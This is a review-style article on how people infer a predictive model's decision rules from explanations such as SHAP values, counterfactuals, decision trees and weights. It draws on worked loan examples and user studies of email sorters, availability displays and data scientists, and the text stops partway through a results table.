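# How people infer a model's decision rules when they can inspect but not change it

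## What can be learned about a model by looking at it

A predictive model is a procedure, usually fitted to past data, that takes information about a case and returns an output, such as a score or a category. Each piece of information the model uses, such as an applicant's income or a word in an email, is a feature. The model's decision rule is its mapping from features to output, even if nobody could write that mapping out as if-then statements. Such models now influence loan rates, insurance rates, hiring and criminal justice. Most people who deal with a model never see its decision rule, so they infer which features drive the outputs from what it returned in particular cases, often with an explanation attached.

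How well a person can infer a model's decision rules depends on what they can do with it. With inspection only, they see fixed cases, the model's outputs and perhaps explanations, but can't change the inputs or the model. An applicant holding a refusal letter is in this position. With editing access, a person can change an input and see the new output. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes auditors working this way, feeding new inputs to an algorithm and reviewing the outputs without needing to know its design. Correcting a model goes further, because the person changes the decision rule itself, for example by removing a feature.

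### Four loan applications

Suppose a bank's model has decided four loan applications and could be using two features, annual income in thousands and years in the current job. The table shows the four cases, followed by a fifth that nobody has submitted. The last two columns show what two candidate rules would return.

| Income | Years in job | Model's output | "Income at least 40" | "Years at least 5" |
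|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | refused | refuse | refuse |
| 35 | 3 | refused | refuse | refuse |
| 50 | 6 | approved | approve | approve |
| 60 | 8 | approved | approve | approve |
| 50 | 2 | unknown | approve | refuse |

Both rules fit all four decisions. Studying the same rows more closely will not distinguish them, because income and years in the job rise together. A hundred more applicants would not help either if they followed the same pattern. Instead, one could test the rules by changing the applicant at (50, 6) from 6 years to 2 and running the model again. Approval would eliminate the years rule, and refusal would eliminate the income rule.

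The model might also require both conditions or accept either, so one edit is not enough to identify the rule. If the model approves (50, 2), the rule could be "income" or "either". If it refuses, the rule could be "years" or "both". A second edit, to (30, 6), would show which of the remaining two is right. The exact cutoff would still be unknown, since any income figure above 35 and up to 50 fits the original cases. Still, two well-chosen inputs can distinguish rules that the four real ones could not, and in experiments people who could explore inputs have scored higher on quizzes about the model.

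People who can only inspect a model have to get the missing information from a real applicant at (50, 2), if the file happens to contain one, or from an explanation. The value of an explanation depends largely on whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects what the model computes. A bank could print "income below 40" under the refusals of a model that uses only years in the job. That explanation would be wrong about the model, even though it would match every decision in the table and seem reasonable to most readers.

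Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so a faithful one may name a feature that looks absurd. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need one. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because most explanations simplify the model and will be inaccurate for some inputs.

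### What each kind of explanation states

Explanations differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global understanding of the patterns a model follows in general from local understanding of the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application. We can compare several common kinds of explanation using the refused applicant at (35, 3). The bank's true rule is "income at least 40" unless a different model is specified.

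If-then rules list conditions and the output that follows. For this applicant, the rule is "if income is below 40, refuse." A decision tree arranges such rules as a series of questions and covers every possible applicant. An anchor rule is local. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes it as giving conditions under which the model will very probably return the same output as in the case at hand. The anchor "income below 40" therefore explains the refusal but doesn't show what happens to applicants above 40.

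A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose the bank used such a model instead, with 1 point for each thousand of income, 4 points for each year in the job, and approval from 60 points. It too reproduces all four decisions, with scores of 38, 47, 74 and 92. The applicant at (35, 3) gets 35 points from income and 12 from years. Income supplies most of this score even though the weight on years is four times as large, because a weight depends on the unit in which its feature is measured. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, note that weights show which features have more influence but not how to change a decision, whereas rules give explicit thresholds. That is a little too strong, because a reader who also knows the cutoff can calculate that this applicant is 13 points short and needs another 13 thousand of income.

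Local feature importance gives each feature's contribution to one particular output. Some methods, such as LIME, fit a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs close to the case. Another widely used version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the distance to the actual output among the features. To do so it borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players: reveal the features one at a time, record how much each shifts the expected output, and average over all the orders in which one could reveal them. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another this reduces to

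contribution = weight × (feature's value − feature's average value).

The four applicants average 43.75 in income and 4.75 years in the job, so the linear model's average score is 62.75. For the applicant (35, 3), income contributes −8.75 and years contribute −7, which lowers the score to 47. Under the true rule, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 0.5, and for this applicant income contributes −0.5 and years contribute 0. If the bank had used the years rule, income would have contributed 0 and years −0.5. This faithful explanation therefore distinguishes the two rules without any edit to the model.

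Feature contributions explain a decision only to a reader who knows how they were calculated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods of this type and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. One assumption is the reference, which is the case or set of cases with which the method compares the applicant. Compared with the approved applicant at (60, 8), income contributes −1. Compared with the applicant at (30, 2), whom the model also refused, income contributes 0, even though it is the only feature the model uses. Both figures are correct. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading a contribution as the effect of changing a feature. The −0.5 for income does not show that raising income to 39 would change nothing, while raising it to 40 would get the applicant approved. The choice of method also matters a good deal in practice. They cite a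 comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5.

A second assumption concerns correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing Shapley values. The interventional way breaks the correlation by pairing the applicant's income with other people's years in the job, and it gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores. It produced the −0.5 and 0 above. The observational way keeps the correlation. Among the four applicants, either 3 years in the job or an income of 35 is enough to tell that the model refused someone. Each feature therefore gets −0.25 whichever of the two rules the bank uses, so a reader can't tell the rules apart from these values, just as they couldn't from the table.

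The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but observational values still gave it some of the importance. They do not regard this as a defect in general, because when they simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, observational values recovered more of the responsible genes than interventional values did. For loans, they recommend interventional values. Using records from a lending site, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional values. These values are the better choice for someone who wants to know what the bank's model does, although computing them means running the model on combinations of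 features that may never occur.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that they would have been offered one on £45,000. Their definition keeps all other variables constant. For (35, 3), the counterfactual is that the model would have approved with an income of 40 and the same 3 years in the job. That eliminates the years rule and the rule requiring both conditions, but not the "either" rule, under which 5 years in the job would also have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues stress that several counterfactuals can hold for one case, and often prefer to supply a varied set, so a feature's absence from a single counterfactual is no evidence that the model ignores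 it.

Response curves show how the output for one case would change if a single feature varied and the rest stayed fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed them as individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. For (35, 3), the income curve jumps from refusal to approval at 40, and the years curve stays flat at refusal. Of the four candidate rules, only the income rule fits both curves. Under the years rule, only the years curve would jump. Both curves would jump under "either", and neither would under "both".

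Curves that show how a model's prediction changes with one feature can hide that feature's effect when they are averaged over many cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised or lowered the outcome equally steeply, depending on the sign of another feature. The fitted model's average curve was nearly flat, as though the feature had no effect, but the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

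Similar examples justify an output with a known case that the model treats as close to this one. For (35, 3), the natural choice is the refused applicant at (30, 2). This example doesn't help show which rule the model uses, because the two applicants are alike on both features and either rule refuses them both. An applicant at (35, 9) whom the model had also refused would be much more informative.

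Counterfactuals and response curves show what a model outputs when its inputs are altered. But the reader is still only inspecting, because whoever produced the explanation chose the alterations and the reader cannot ask for others. The reader's remaining task is to take from the explanation what it states and no more, and people often fail at this.

### How researchers measure what a person has understood

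The usual tests come from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what change to the input would change it. Hase and Bansal used a variant, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had allowed for, in which the researchers made the edits and asked people to predict the model's response. This is easier to run at scale. Rawshan and colleagues kept closer to the original test by asking participants to pick one feature and move a slider as little as they thought necessary to flip the output. Participants did not see the model's output for the altered case, so the slider did not give them editing access.

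A person can score well on forward simulation without knowing which features the model uses. Someone who believes in the years rule will correctly predict the income model's output for (32, 1), for (55, 7) and for any other applicant in whom the two features agree. Only a case like (50, 2), where they disagree, exposes the error. Counterfactual simulation is a stricter test here, because the same person would try to change the model's output for the applicant at (35, 3) by adding years, and fail. People can also score well for reasons unrelated to understanding. Hase and Bansal point out that some explanations practically state the model's output, and that three earlier studies tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them. In their own study, they tested people on different inputs and balanced the cases where the model was right and wrong, so that knowing the true answer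 would not be enough to predict the output.

A person may correctly name income as the only feature a model uses but place the cutoff at 50 when it is actually 40, and so mispredict every applicant with an income between the two. Asking which features matter and asking for predictions are therefore separate measurements, and a person can do well on either one and badly on the other.

A person's sense of having understood a model is a third measure. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behavior, and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation. This is a reason not to substitute satisfaction for either of the other measures, although rating an explanation is not quite the same as rating one's own understanding. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and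 colleagues (2019) recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards to study the mental model a person has formed. An interview can reveal that the person who scored perfectly was thinking about years in the job.

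## What people say as they read an explanation, in the laboratory and at work

In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever passes through their minds while they work on a task, instead of being interviewed afterwards. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that speaking changes thinking only when the instructions ask for information that the person would not otherwise have attended to. The meta-analysis *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) compared people who spoke with people who worked in silence, across 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud made no measurable difference to performance (r = −0.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and speech of any kind tended to slow people down.

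In studies of how people read a model's explanations, researchers usually ask participants questions rather than only having them think aloud. They ask what a plot means or why the model chose a certain folder, and a participant who had no theory may form one in order to answer. The answers can reveal beliefs that nobody would have thought to list in a questionnaire. They are a poorer guide to what people conclude when no one asks, and they may make people seem more capable than they would be unprompted, since explaining tends to improve performance.

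### An email sorter on paper

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, recorded 13 students without a computer science background as they read explanations of how two programs had sorted email. The 122 messages came from the mailbox of one employee of Enron, an American energy company, who had filed them under Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Ripper, which learns if-then rules, put 75% of the messages in the same folders as the employee had, compared with 60% for Naive Bayes, which gives every word a weight for every folder. Small word-based sorters like these are now outdated, but rules and lists of positive and negative contributions are still common forms of explanation.

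Each message came with one of three explanations. The rule explanation showed the rule that had decided the folder, above the program's other rules. One rule put a message in Resume if a particular colleague had sent it. Another put a message in Personal if it contained none of the words "Enron", "process", "term" and "link", and messages that matched no rule went to Enron News. The keyword explanation, from naive Bayes, listed up to five words in the message that counted most towards the folder, then up to five that counted most against it. The similarity explanation, also from naive Bayes, opened with "Wow!" and showed the older message whose removal from the training data would have lowered the folder's score the most. It put outlines around up to five important words that the two messages shared.

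The students worked entirely on paper. They first looked through 40 sorted messages to become familiar with the folders. Then, in three 15-minute blocks, one for each kind of explanation, a facilitator handed them printouts one at a time. For each one, they decided whether the folder was right and said, or wrote on the page, how the sorting could improve. The researchers told them that an evolving "virtual email assistant" needed their help. But the researchers had computed every folder and explanation in advance, so the students could only inspect the output, and no comment changed what they saw later.

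Participants took a short comprehension test after each block. To measure what Stumpf and colleagues call shallow understanding, the researchers showed them a message with no folder or explanation and asked where the program would put it, which is forward simulation on a single case. To measure deep understanding, they showed participants a message with its folder but no explanation and asked why the program had put it there.

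Nearly everyone passed the shallow test for rules and keywords, but only 4 of 13 passed it for similarity. On the deep test, a majority explained the rule program's choice with a rule, and some came close to the one it had used. Nearly all explained the keyword program's choice with keywords, including some of the right ones. For similarity, only three came close.

Four right answers out of 13 is roughly what blind guessing among four folders would produce. The successes are harder to interpret, because a participant who filed the test message by common sense would also have passed the shallow test whenever the program's choice was the sensible one. The deep test is less open to this problem, but naming a few relevant keywords doesn't show that a participant knew how the program weighed them. Rules also had the advantage of coming from the more accurate program. Stumpf and colleagues found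 no statistical link between accuracy and the participants' ratings, but with 13 people they could have detected only a strong one.

Nine participants ranked the rules as the easiest explanation to understand, and one chose similarity. Seven preferred the rules and three preferred similarity. Several enjoyed the similarity explanation's chatty wording, and one said it was "almost like a conversation".

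### Words that count against a folder

Readers had particular trouble with the list of negative keywords. Naive Bayes scores each folder much as the bank's linear model scored an applicant, by adding up the weights of the features present in the message, and picks the folder with the highest total. A word gets a negative weight for a folder if its presence points towards other folders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words in a message matter and there are only two folders.

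| Word in the message | Weight for Personal | Weight for Enron News |
|---|---|---|
| love | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| things | +1.0 | 0 |
| trader | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| **Score** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

The message goes to Personal, even though "trader" has pulled the Personal score down from 3 to 1.5. Without that word the scores would be 3 and −1, and the program would be much surer of its choice. The keyword explanation would therefore give "love" and "things" as the reasons for Personal, and add that the program would be more certain if "trader" were not in the message. In a real example from the study, the reasons for Personal were "ill", "love", "better", "things" and "god", and the negative list contained "keep", "find", "trader", "book" and "general". ("Ill" seems to be "I'll" without its apostrophe.)

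No participant commented favorably on the negative list. One asked what it meant. Another repeated its wording as a question: "If those words weren't in the message?" The list was accurate, but understanding it required two unfamiliar steps. The reader has to accept that a message can contain evidence against the folder it was put in, and then imagine the message without that evidence. Anyone who expects an explanation to give reasons for the decision will look for one in the negative list and not find it.

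Other remarks are ambiguous. One participant who objected that "include" belonged among the positive words may have misunderstood the list, or understood it and disagreed about the word. The participant who had puzzled over the missing words also said that the negative words should have more importance. In the example, doubling the weight of "trader" for Personal from −1.5 to −3 would lower the Personal score to 0 and send the message to Enron News. That would backfire if the reader wanted to keep the message in Personal, but the request makes sense if the reader thought the message was misfiled. At least one participant followed the logic and could see why "Houston" counted as negative. The format clearly confused people, but we can't tell from the remarks how many of them got the sign wrong.

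Nearly all of the same participants passed the keyword tests, but they could have done so by attending only to the positive words. A test message whose folder depended on a negative word would have distinguished participants who understood the whole sum from those who had learned only how the positive words contributed to it.

Stumpf and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to leave out the negative list, but a reader of the example would then see +3 for Personal and could not know that the score was only 1.5. The other is to list words with strong negative weights that are absent from the message, because their absence makes the program more confident. This avoids puzzling readers with contrary evidence from the message. But an absent word adds nothing to the sum, so it helps a folder only by comparison with a message that contains it, and the reader would have to imagine that message.

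### "Arbitrary" words and hidden ones

Participants also complained about words that had no obvious connection with a folder's topic. One called "day", "soon" and "listed" "incredibly arbitrary keywords", and "energy" drew a similar complaint. A program that learns from only 122 messages is likely to pick up accidental differences between folders. These complaints concern plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and are little evidence of whether the list was faithful. If "soon" did influence the program, it was among the most useful words listed, because it exposed a weakness. The opposite error is to approve of a rule because it looks sensible. One participant praised the rule that filed everything from a particular colleague under Resume as "a really good filter", though it would also have filed that colleague's unrelated messages there.

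The researchers counted 331 suggested changes, including complaints that implied one. Of these, 53% asked for different features, usually by adding or dropping a word. Another 12% asked for a different weight, and 10% for a different way of extracting features, such as recognizing web addresses. Combinations, such as a first name with a last name, made up 5%, and relations, such as the sender being chair of the company, made up 4%. The remaining 16% included changes to the learning algorithm. About two thirds of the suggestions drew on knowledge of English or on common sense. Participants were largely comparing the program with how they would have sorted the mail themselves.

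These percentages describe 13 people whom the researchers had asked for improvements. A few talkative participants could account for many of the 331, and the figures don't measure how often readers object without being asked. A group this small will also miss some beliefs. If one person in ten holds a particular misconception, there is about a one in four chance that none of 13 participants will hold it.

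Several suggestions rested on mistaken ideas about what the program did. One participant said it must look at different forms of the same word, although it already stripped word endings before learning. The same participant argued for "bankruptcy" because it appeared repeatedly in a message, although the program recorded only whether a word occurred, not how often. The printout did not show that the program stripped word endings or ignored repetition.

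In the clearest case, a participant reading a similarity explanation complained that "points" was the only keyword. The program had used all the words in the message, but the explanation outlined only those with the highest weights that also appeared in the older message. The complaint was a fair criticism of the printout but wrong about the program. Any explanation that shows only the most important features can lead readers to the same mistake, since a short list looks the same whether the model used one feature or a hundred. Another participant wondered why "qualifications" was missing from a keyword list that was limited to five words.

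Suggestions that sound right may not improve a model either. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, reported the same think-aloud study again and then built the participants' advice into naive Bayes, for example by forcing the weight of a recommended word to be positive. Compared with a version that learned only from the corrected folders, this version was on average about 5% less accurate with the advice on keyword explanations and about 3% less accurate with the advice on similarity explanations. This was partly because people tended to recommend words the program had already learned, such as "enron" for Enron News. The comparison covered two folders and one way of using the advice, so it doesn't show whether user feedback helps in general. But it weakens the inference that a model needs a word because its explanation leaves that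 word out.

### Six weeks with a display on the door

The students had 15 minutes with each kind of explanation, whereas the eight office workers in *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) spent six weeks using a system that estimated whether their managers were free to talk. The workers belonged to a university's human resources department and knew nothing of programming or machine learning. A touch screen outside each of four managers' offices showed a color between red (do not interrupt) and green (come in). Each screen's estimate came from a statistical model that the researchers had trained for three months on the manager's own hourly reports. The model used signals such as keyboard and mouse activity, open windows on the computer, nearby wireless access points and sound. The researchers then froze the models, so they did not change while the workers tried to understand them.

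One group of workers saw only the color. The other also saw up to three features that contributed most to the current estimate, in plain phrases such as "talking detected". The researchers simplified this explanation by leaving out features that they could not put into understandable words. For one manager, the features they could present gave 86.5% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the full model. The researchers interviewed each worker once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart, asking what the system sensed, which signals mattered most and how it combined them.

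The workers named fewer sensors as the weeks passed, and by the end they still mentioned, on average, only 1.75 of those they had named in the first week. But the number they named correctly hardly changed, from 2.1 to 2.0. They had become more accurate by dropping wrong guesses and had learned almost nothing new about what the system sensed. Seeing the features made no significant difference. Workers who learned of a new sensor from the display one week had nearly always forgotten it by the next, except for sound.

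Workers sometimes ruled out a sensor for poor reasons. One correctly ruled out cameras, but without evidence, calling them "too Big Brother". Another ruled out sound, which the system did use, because the display had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office. She had in effect changed an input and watched the output, but a feature can influence a model without changing every output, and other signals may have changed at the same time.

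Beliefs about how the system combined its inputs hardly changed. Two workers described a series of yes-or-no rules. Two thought the system recognized an activity, such as writing a report, and looked up its priority. Three thought it compared current activity with a past average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager was setting the color by hand. When the display was red and the manager was plainly available, this worker thought the manager had finished a task and "hadn't hit the key".

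The participant who believed in a remote control was in the group that saw the features, and took them as the manager's justification for the chosen color. Tullio and colleagues conclude that the feedback was too low-level to correct a wrong idea of how the whole system worked. The phrase "talking detected" is compatible with a list of rules, a comparison against an average or, less plausibly, a remote control. As with the loan decisions that fitted two different rules, seeing more of the same output could not show which explanation was right.

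Tullio and colleagues regard the stability of these accounts as a sign that the interviews were reliable. The interviews may also have caused some of that stability, since people who have to describe their whole theory every week may simply repeat it, and several workers had little confidence in theirs by the end. Eight workers are too few to establish how common any of these beliefs is, but the study shows that a belief as wrong as the one about the remote control can survive weeks of daily contact with faithful but partial explanations. A single laboratory session could have uncovered that belief, but not how long it lasted.

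### Data scientists and their plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who knew more about machine learning than the students and office workers did. They first interviewed six about problems in their daily work. They then gave 11 others at a large technology company a notebook containing 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Five had SHAP, and six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so that a plot of the curves displays the model itself. The researchers watched them explore and asked questions related to six common problems.

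| Problem | Form it took in the study | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker", "Federal Govt" | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 |
| Data out of date | Question about using the model today | 10 |
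| Too few cases to debug from | Request for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six flaws, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Even this average overstates what participants noticed unaided, because the questions about old data and about the 20 errors came close to revealing the problem. Of 44 possible detections of the four flaws in the data itself, participants made 11. They still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

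The false ages created a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, which the plots showed accurately. One participant concluded from them that being 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This data scientist accepted an absurd age effect, whereas email users had objected to words that looked arbitrary. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because Stumpf and colleagues had asked for improvements and Kaur and colleagues asked what the plots showed. The tools' reputation also played a part, with another participant reasoning that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two of the 11 participants made little use of the tool, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its values.

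These 11 could run their own code, so they could do more than inspect. In a follow-up survey, Kaur and colleagues showed the same data, models and plots to 197 data scientists, who could only look. When asked to describe the axis that showed the scores, 5.6% did so accurately for plots of a single prediction, 1.9% for plots of one feature's effect, and the same share for plots of overall importance. Around half did not understand the plots at all, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. In the loan example, that would mean reading income's contribution of −8.75 as the applicant's score.

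About half of the respondents, chosen at random, received scrambled plots, in which the labels of the most and least important features were swapped. They were less confident in the model than people with correct plots, though the model was the same, but the two groups did not differ in their confidence that the explanations were reasonable. As with "points", readers blamed the model for a fault in the explanation, though here they could not tell the two apart. Scrambling made no detectable difference to how ready they thought the model was for use, and about two thirds of respondents across all the groups rated it as ready. One respondent with scrambled plots put together a story about education, marriage and full-time work that "makes actual sense". Respondents with more experience of machine learning gave lower ratings on average, although one with four years of experience saw no "red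 flags" in a scrambled plot.

The 2020 study had no group without plots, so it could not show whether the plots had made understanding worse. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 practitioners that included such a group and again used the income data. People who had the model but no ready-made explanations answered 59% of the questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 44% for those with GAM plots and 42% for those with SHAP plots. People without plots also spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while those with plots spent four or five, and were far more likely to read documentation and write code. Many people with plots chose answers that the researchers had designed to look right at a glance. The plots seem to have done harm largely because people who had them thought they could stop early, which the 2020 transcripts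 could only suggest.

Experience changes which mistakes people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists think aloud over SHAP plots of a model that predicted who survived the Titanic. Novices studied every plot and treated SHAP as the truth about the model. Experts skimmed, checked the plots against their own expectations and often went back to their usual methods. Novices scored 80.9% on a ten-question quiz and experts 74.2%, but the groups were so small and the scores so spread out that the gap could easily be due to chance. In the recordings, when a plot suggested that the model had fitted itself to a few unusual passengers, several experts concluded that SHAP was unreliable and relied on it less. Only two experts recognized that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped them see it.

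## The shortcuts people use to work out a model's rule

Think-aloud sessions can record both the steps people take from an explanation to a guess about the model and the beliefs they end up with. Rawshan and colleagues recorded these steps with 24 undergraduates, built them into a computer simulation of a human reader called CoXAM, and compared its answers with those of 340 people online. Participants had to work out the behavior of two small neural networks, each using six features. One sorted wines by quality from chemical measurements, and the other sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous from physical traits. Participants saw the categories only as Type 1 and Type 2, so that they would rely less on what they already knew.

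Each student used two explanations in turn. One gave a weight for every feature plus a constant, and a total above zero meant Type 2. The other was a decision tree. Both were approximations of the whole network rather than explanations of a single case. In the first ten trials with each explanation, students predicted the network's output from memory, predicted it again with the explanation in view, and then saw the right answer. In the next ten, the slider trials, they tried to change the output by moving one feature and did not learn whether they had succeeded.

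The experimenters partly guided the students. The tutorial on weights also suggested the shortcut of focusing on features that usually make large contributions. Some of the strategies below may therefore be ones people follow when told to, rather than ones they would have come up with themselves.

### Predicting an output

Some students used what Rawshan and colleagues call approximate calculation. They multiplied weights by values and added the results, but rounded the numbers and left out features that seemed to contribute little. One dropped acidity and sulfur dioxide as "just fractions of the values". For the bank's linear model and the applicant at (35, 3), this method would give 35 points from income and about 10 from years, well short of the cutoff of 60. Rounding doesn't change the result there, but it can when the total is near the cutoff. One student found such cases hard to decide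 because the exact arithmetic was too complicated.

Others skipped the multiplication. They remembered whether each weight was positive or negative and looked at a bar showing whether the feature's value was high or low. One noted that a mushroom was very wide and that width had a negative weight, "so maybe it is Type 1". This shortcut can mislead because the bar shows the feature's value, not its contribution, so a feature with a long bar and a tiny weight will look more important than it is. Feedback can correct this. After several wines, one student realized that sulphates had "contributed to Type 2 more than I thought".

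Students using a decision tree answered its questions one at a time, starting from the top. For example, one wine had 13% alcohol, above the first cutoff of 11%. Its vinegar taint was below 0.56 and its sulphates, at 0.77, were above 0.5, so it was Type 2. Tracing a path takes no arithmetic and gives the tree's exact answer, as long as the tree is in view. Students working from memory had to recall each feature and cutoff in the right order. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the cutoff was 0.72, and another sometimes could not remember which features the tree used.

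### Changing an output

Some students used the weights to work out how to flip an output. They found how far the total was from zero, chose the feature with the largest weight, and divided the distance by that weight. One student needed to remove 290 points, divided by height's weight of 90, got a little over 3, and suggested lowering the height by 4. The bank's refused applicant at (35, 3) is 13 points short, so this method would divide 13 by 4, the weight for years in the job, and add 3.25 years.

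Choosing the feature with the largest weight gives the smallest change in the feature's own units, but that change may not be possible. One student lowered alcohol to its minimum, but the total still had not crossed zero. Students could not do this calculation without the explanation in view.

In a looser version, people changed the feature they remembered as most influential until the output seemed likely to have flipped. This was the inverse of judging by sign and size, but people could still do it from memory because they needed only a rough sense of each feature's influence.

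Students with a tree looked for a cutoff to cross. Some always used the question at the top (the root), which applies to every case and is easy to remember. Others used the last question on the path, just above the final label (the leaf), because the neighboring label is usually the opposite one. For the wine described above, lowering sulphates below 0.5 gives Type 1. Lowering alcohol below 11, the root cutoff, might not, because it sends the wine to the other side of the tree, where some paths also end in Type 2. The student who traced that wine recalled one such path, for wines with vinegar taint below 0.33 and alcohol above 9.8.

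The strategy that took the least effort was to repeat an earlier change. One student "did the same change of Sulphates as last time". Rawshan and colleagues call this the availability heuristic, which means relying on whatever comes to mind most easily. Repeating a change works only if the new case resembles the old one. Similarly, some participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) predicted a language model's answer to a follow-up question by reusing its first answer.

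### How the simulation produces an answer

CoXAM needs a measure of how clearly a case points one way. For weights, it divides the size of the total by the combined size of the contributions:

e = |sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|

If three features contribute +4, +3 and −0.5, the total is 6.5 and the sizes add up to 7.5, so e is 0.87. If they contribute +4, −3 and −1.5, the total is −0.5 and the sizes add up to 8.5, so e is only 0.06. Someone who follows only the largest feature will say Type 2 both times, which is right for the clear case but wrong for the close one, where the total is negative.

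A lower e makes the simulated reader slower and less reliable. CoXAM uses a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. If we set effort and noise both to 1 for illustration, the simulated reader agrees with the sign of the total 85% of the time when e is 0.87 and 53% of the time when e is 0.06.

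However, the sum includes only the features the reader looks at. In the close case, a reader who looks only at the +4 has an e of 1, so in the simulation that reader is quick, confident and usually wrong. Looking at the −3 as well lowers e to 0.14 but doesn't change the answer. The answer changes only if the reader also looks at the −1.5, which makes the sum negative. A high e therefore means the case looks clear to the reader, who may still be wrong about the model.

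For trees, e is the sum of the distances between the case's values and the cutoffs on its path. This seems a weaker measure, because a wine far above one cutoff and barely above the next would get a high e, even though misjudging one cutoff is enough to send the reader down the wrong branch.

The memory part of CoXAM stores each weight as a separate item. Readers recall an item more easily if they have used it often and recently. They fail to recall it if its strength in memory is below a threshold that varies from person to person. A tree is harder to remember because each question has a feature, a cutoff and a branch. By this account, recalling a path through three questions and its final label takes ten retrievals, compared with six for six weights. A reader can also confuse two cutoffs for the same feature. Readers who judge by sign and size rely on a rough impression of each weight,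 which starts from its sign and improves with feedback. This method is therefore less affected by forgetting, but it takes several cases to become useful.

CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time needed. It allows one second for reading a number and two for a mental calculation, and a separate setting determines how much each simulated person minds spending time. A small neural network learned by trial and error, on four other datasets, which strategies tend to balance accuracy and time well. The network then picks a strategy and the number of features to look at for each case. The more a simulated person minds spending time, the fewer features they look at.

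### When weights or rules served people better

The 340 online participants had passed a comprehension test that excluded 300 others, so the results describe people who understood the basic instructions. Each participant was given explanations as weights, a tree or a random mixture of the two, and completed 40 predictions and 40 slider trials, for a total of more than 27,000 trials across the study. Participants could see the explanation in only some of these trials. The researchers chose cases in which the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so following it perfectly would have produced a score of 90% on the predictions, and guessing would have produced about 50%.

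People with the tree in view predicted 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines correctly. From memory, they predicted 63.9% of each. Having the weights in view made no significant difference, which Rawshan and colleagues take as a sign that weights are easier to internalize. The wine results support this, since people relying on memory scored 72.3% after learning weights and 63.9% after learning the tree. The mushroom results are less convincing, because people scored only 65.6% with the weights in view and so had little benefit to lose when the weights were removed.

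People predicted wines from memory better with weights, and predicted mushrooms better with the tree when they could see it. The mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, which suit a tree, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Longer explanations, with six weights instead of three or three levels of questions instead of two, had no significant effect.

Changing the output was harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of slider trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. On mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between explanations. The simulation suggests that the explanations themselves caused many of these failures. The table shows how often each simulated strategy flipped the explanation's output and the network's output when the explanation was visible.

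| Simulated strategy | Wine: explanation flips | Wine: network flips | Mushrooms: explanation flips | Mushrooms: network flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
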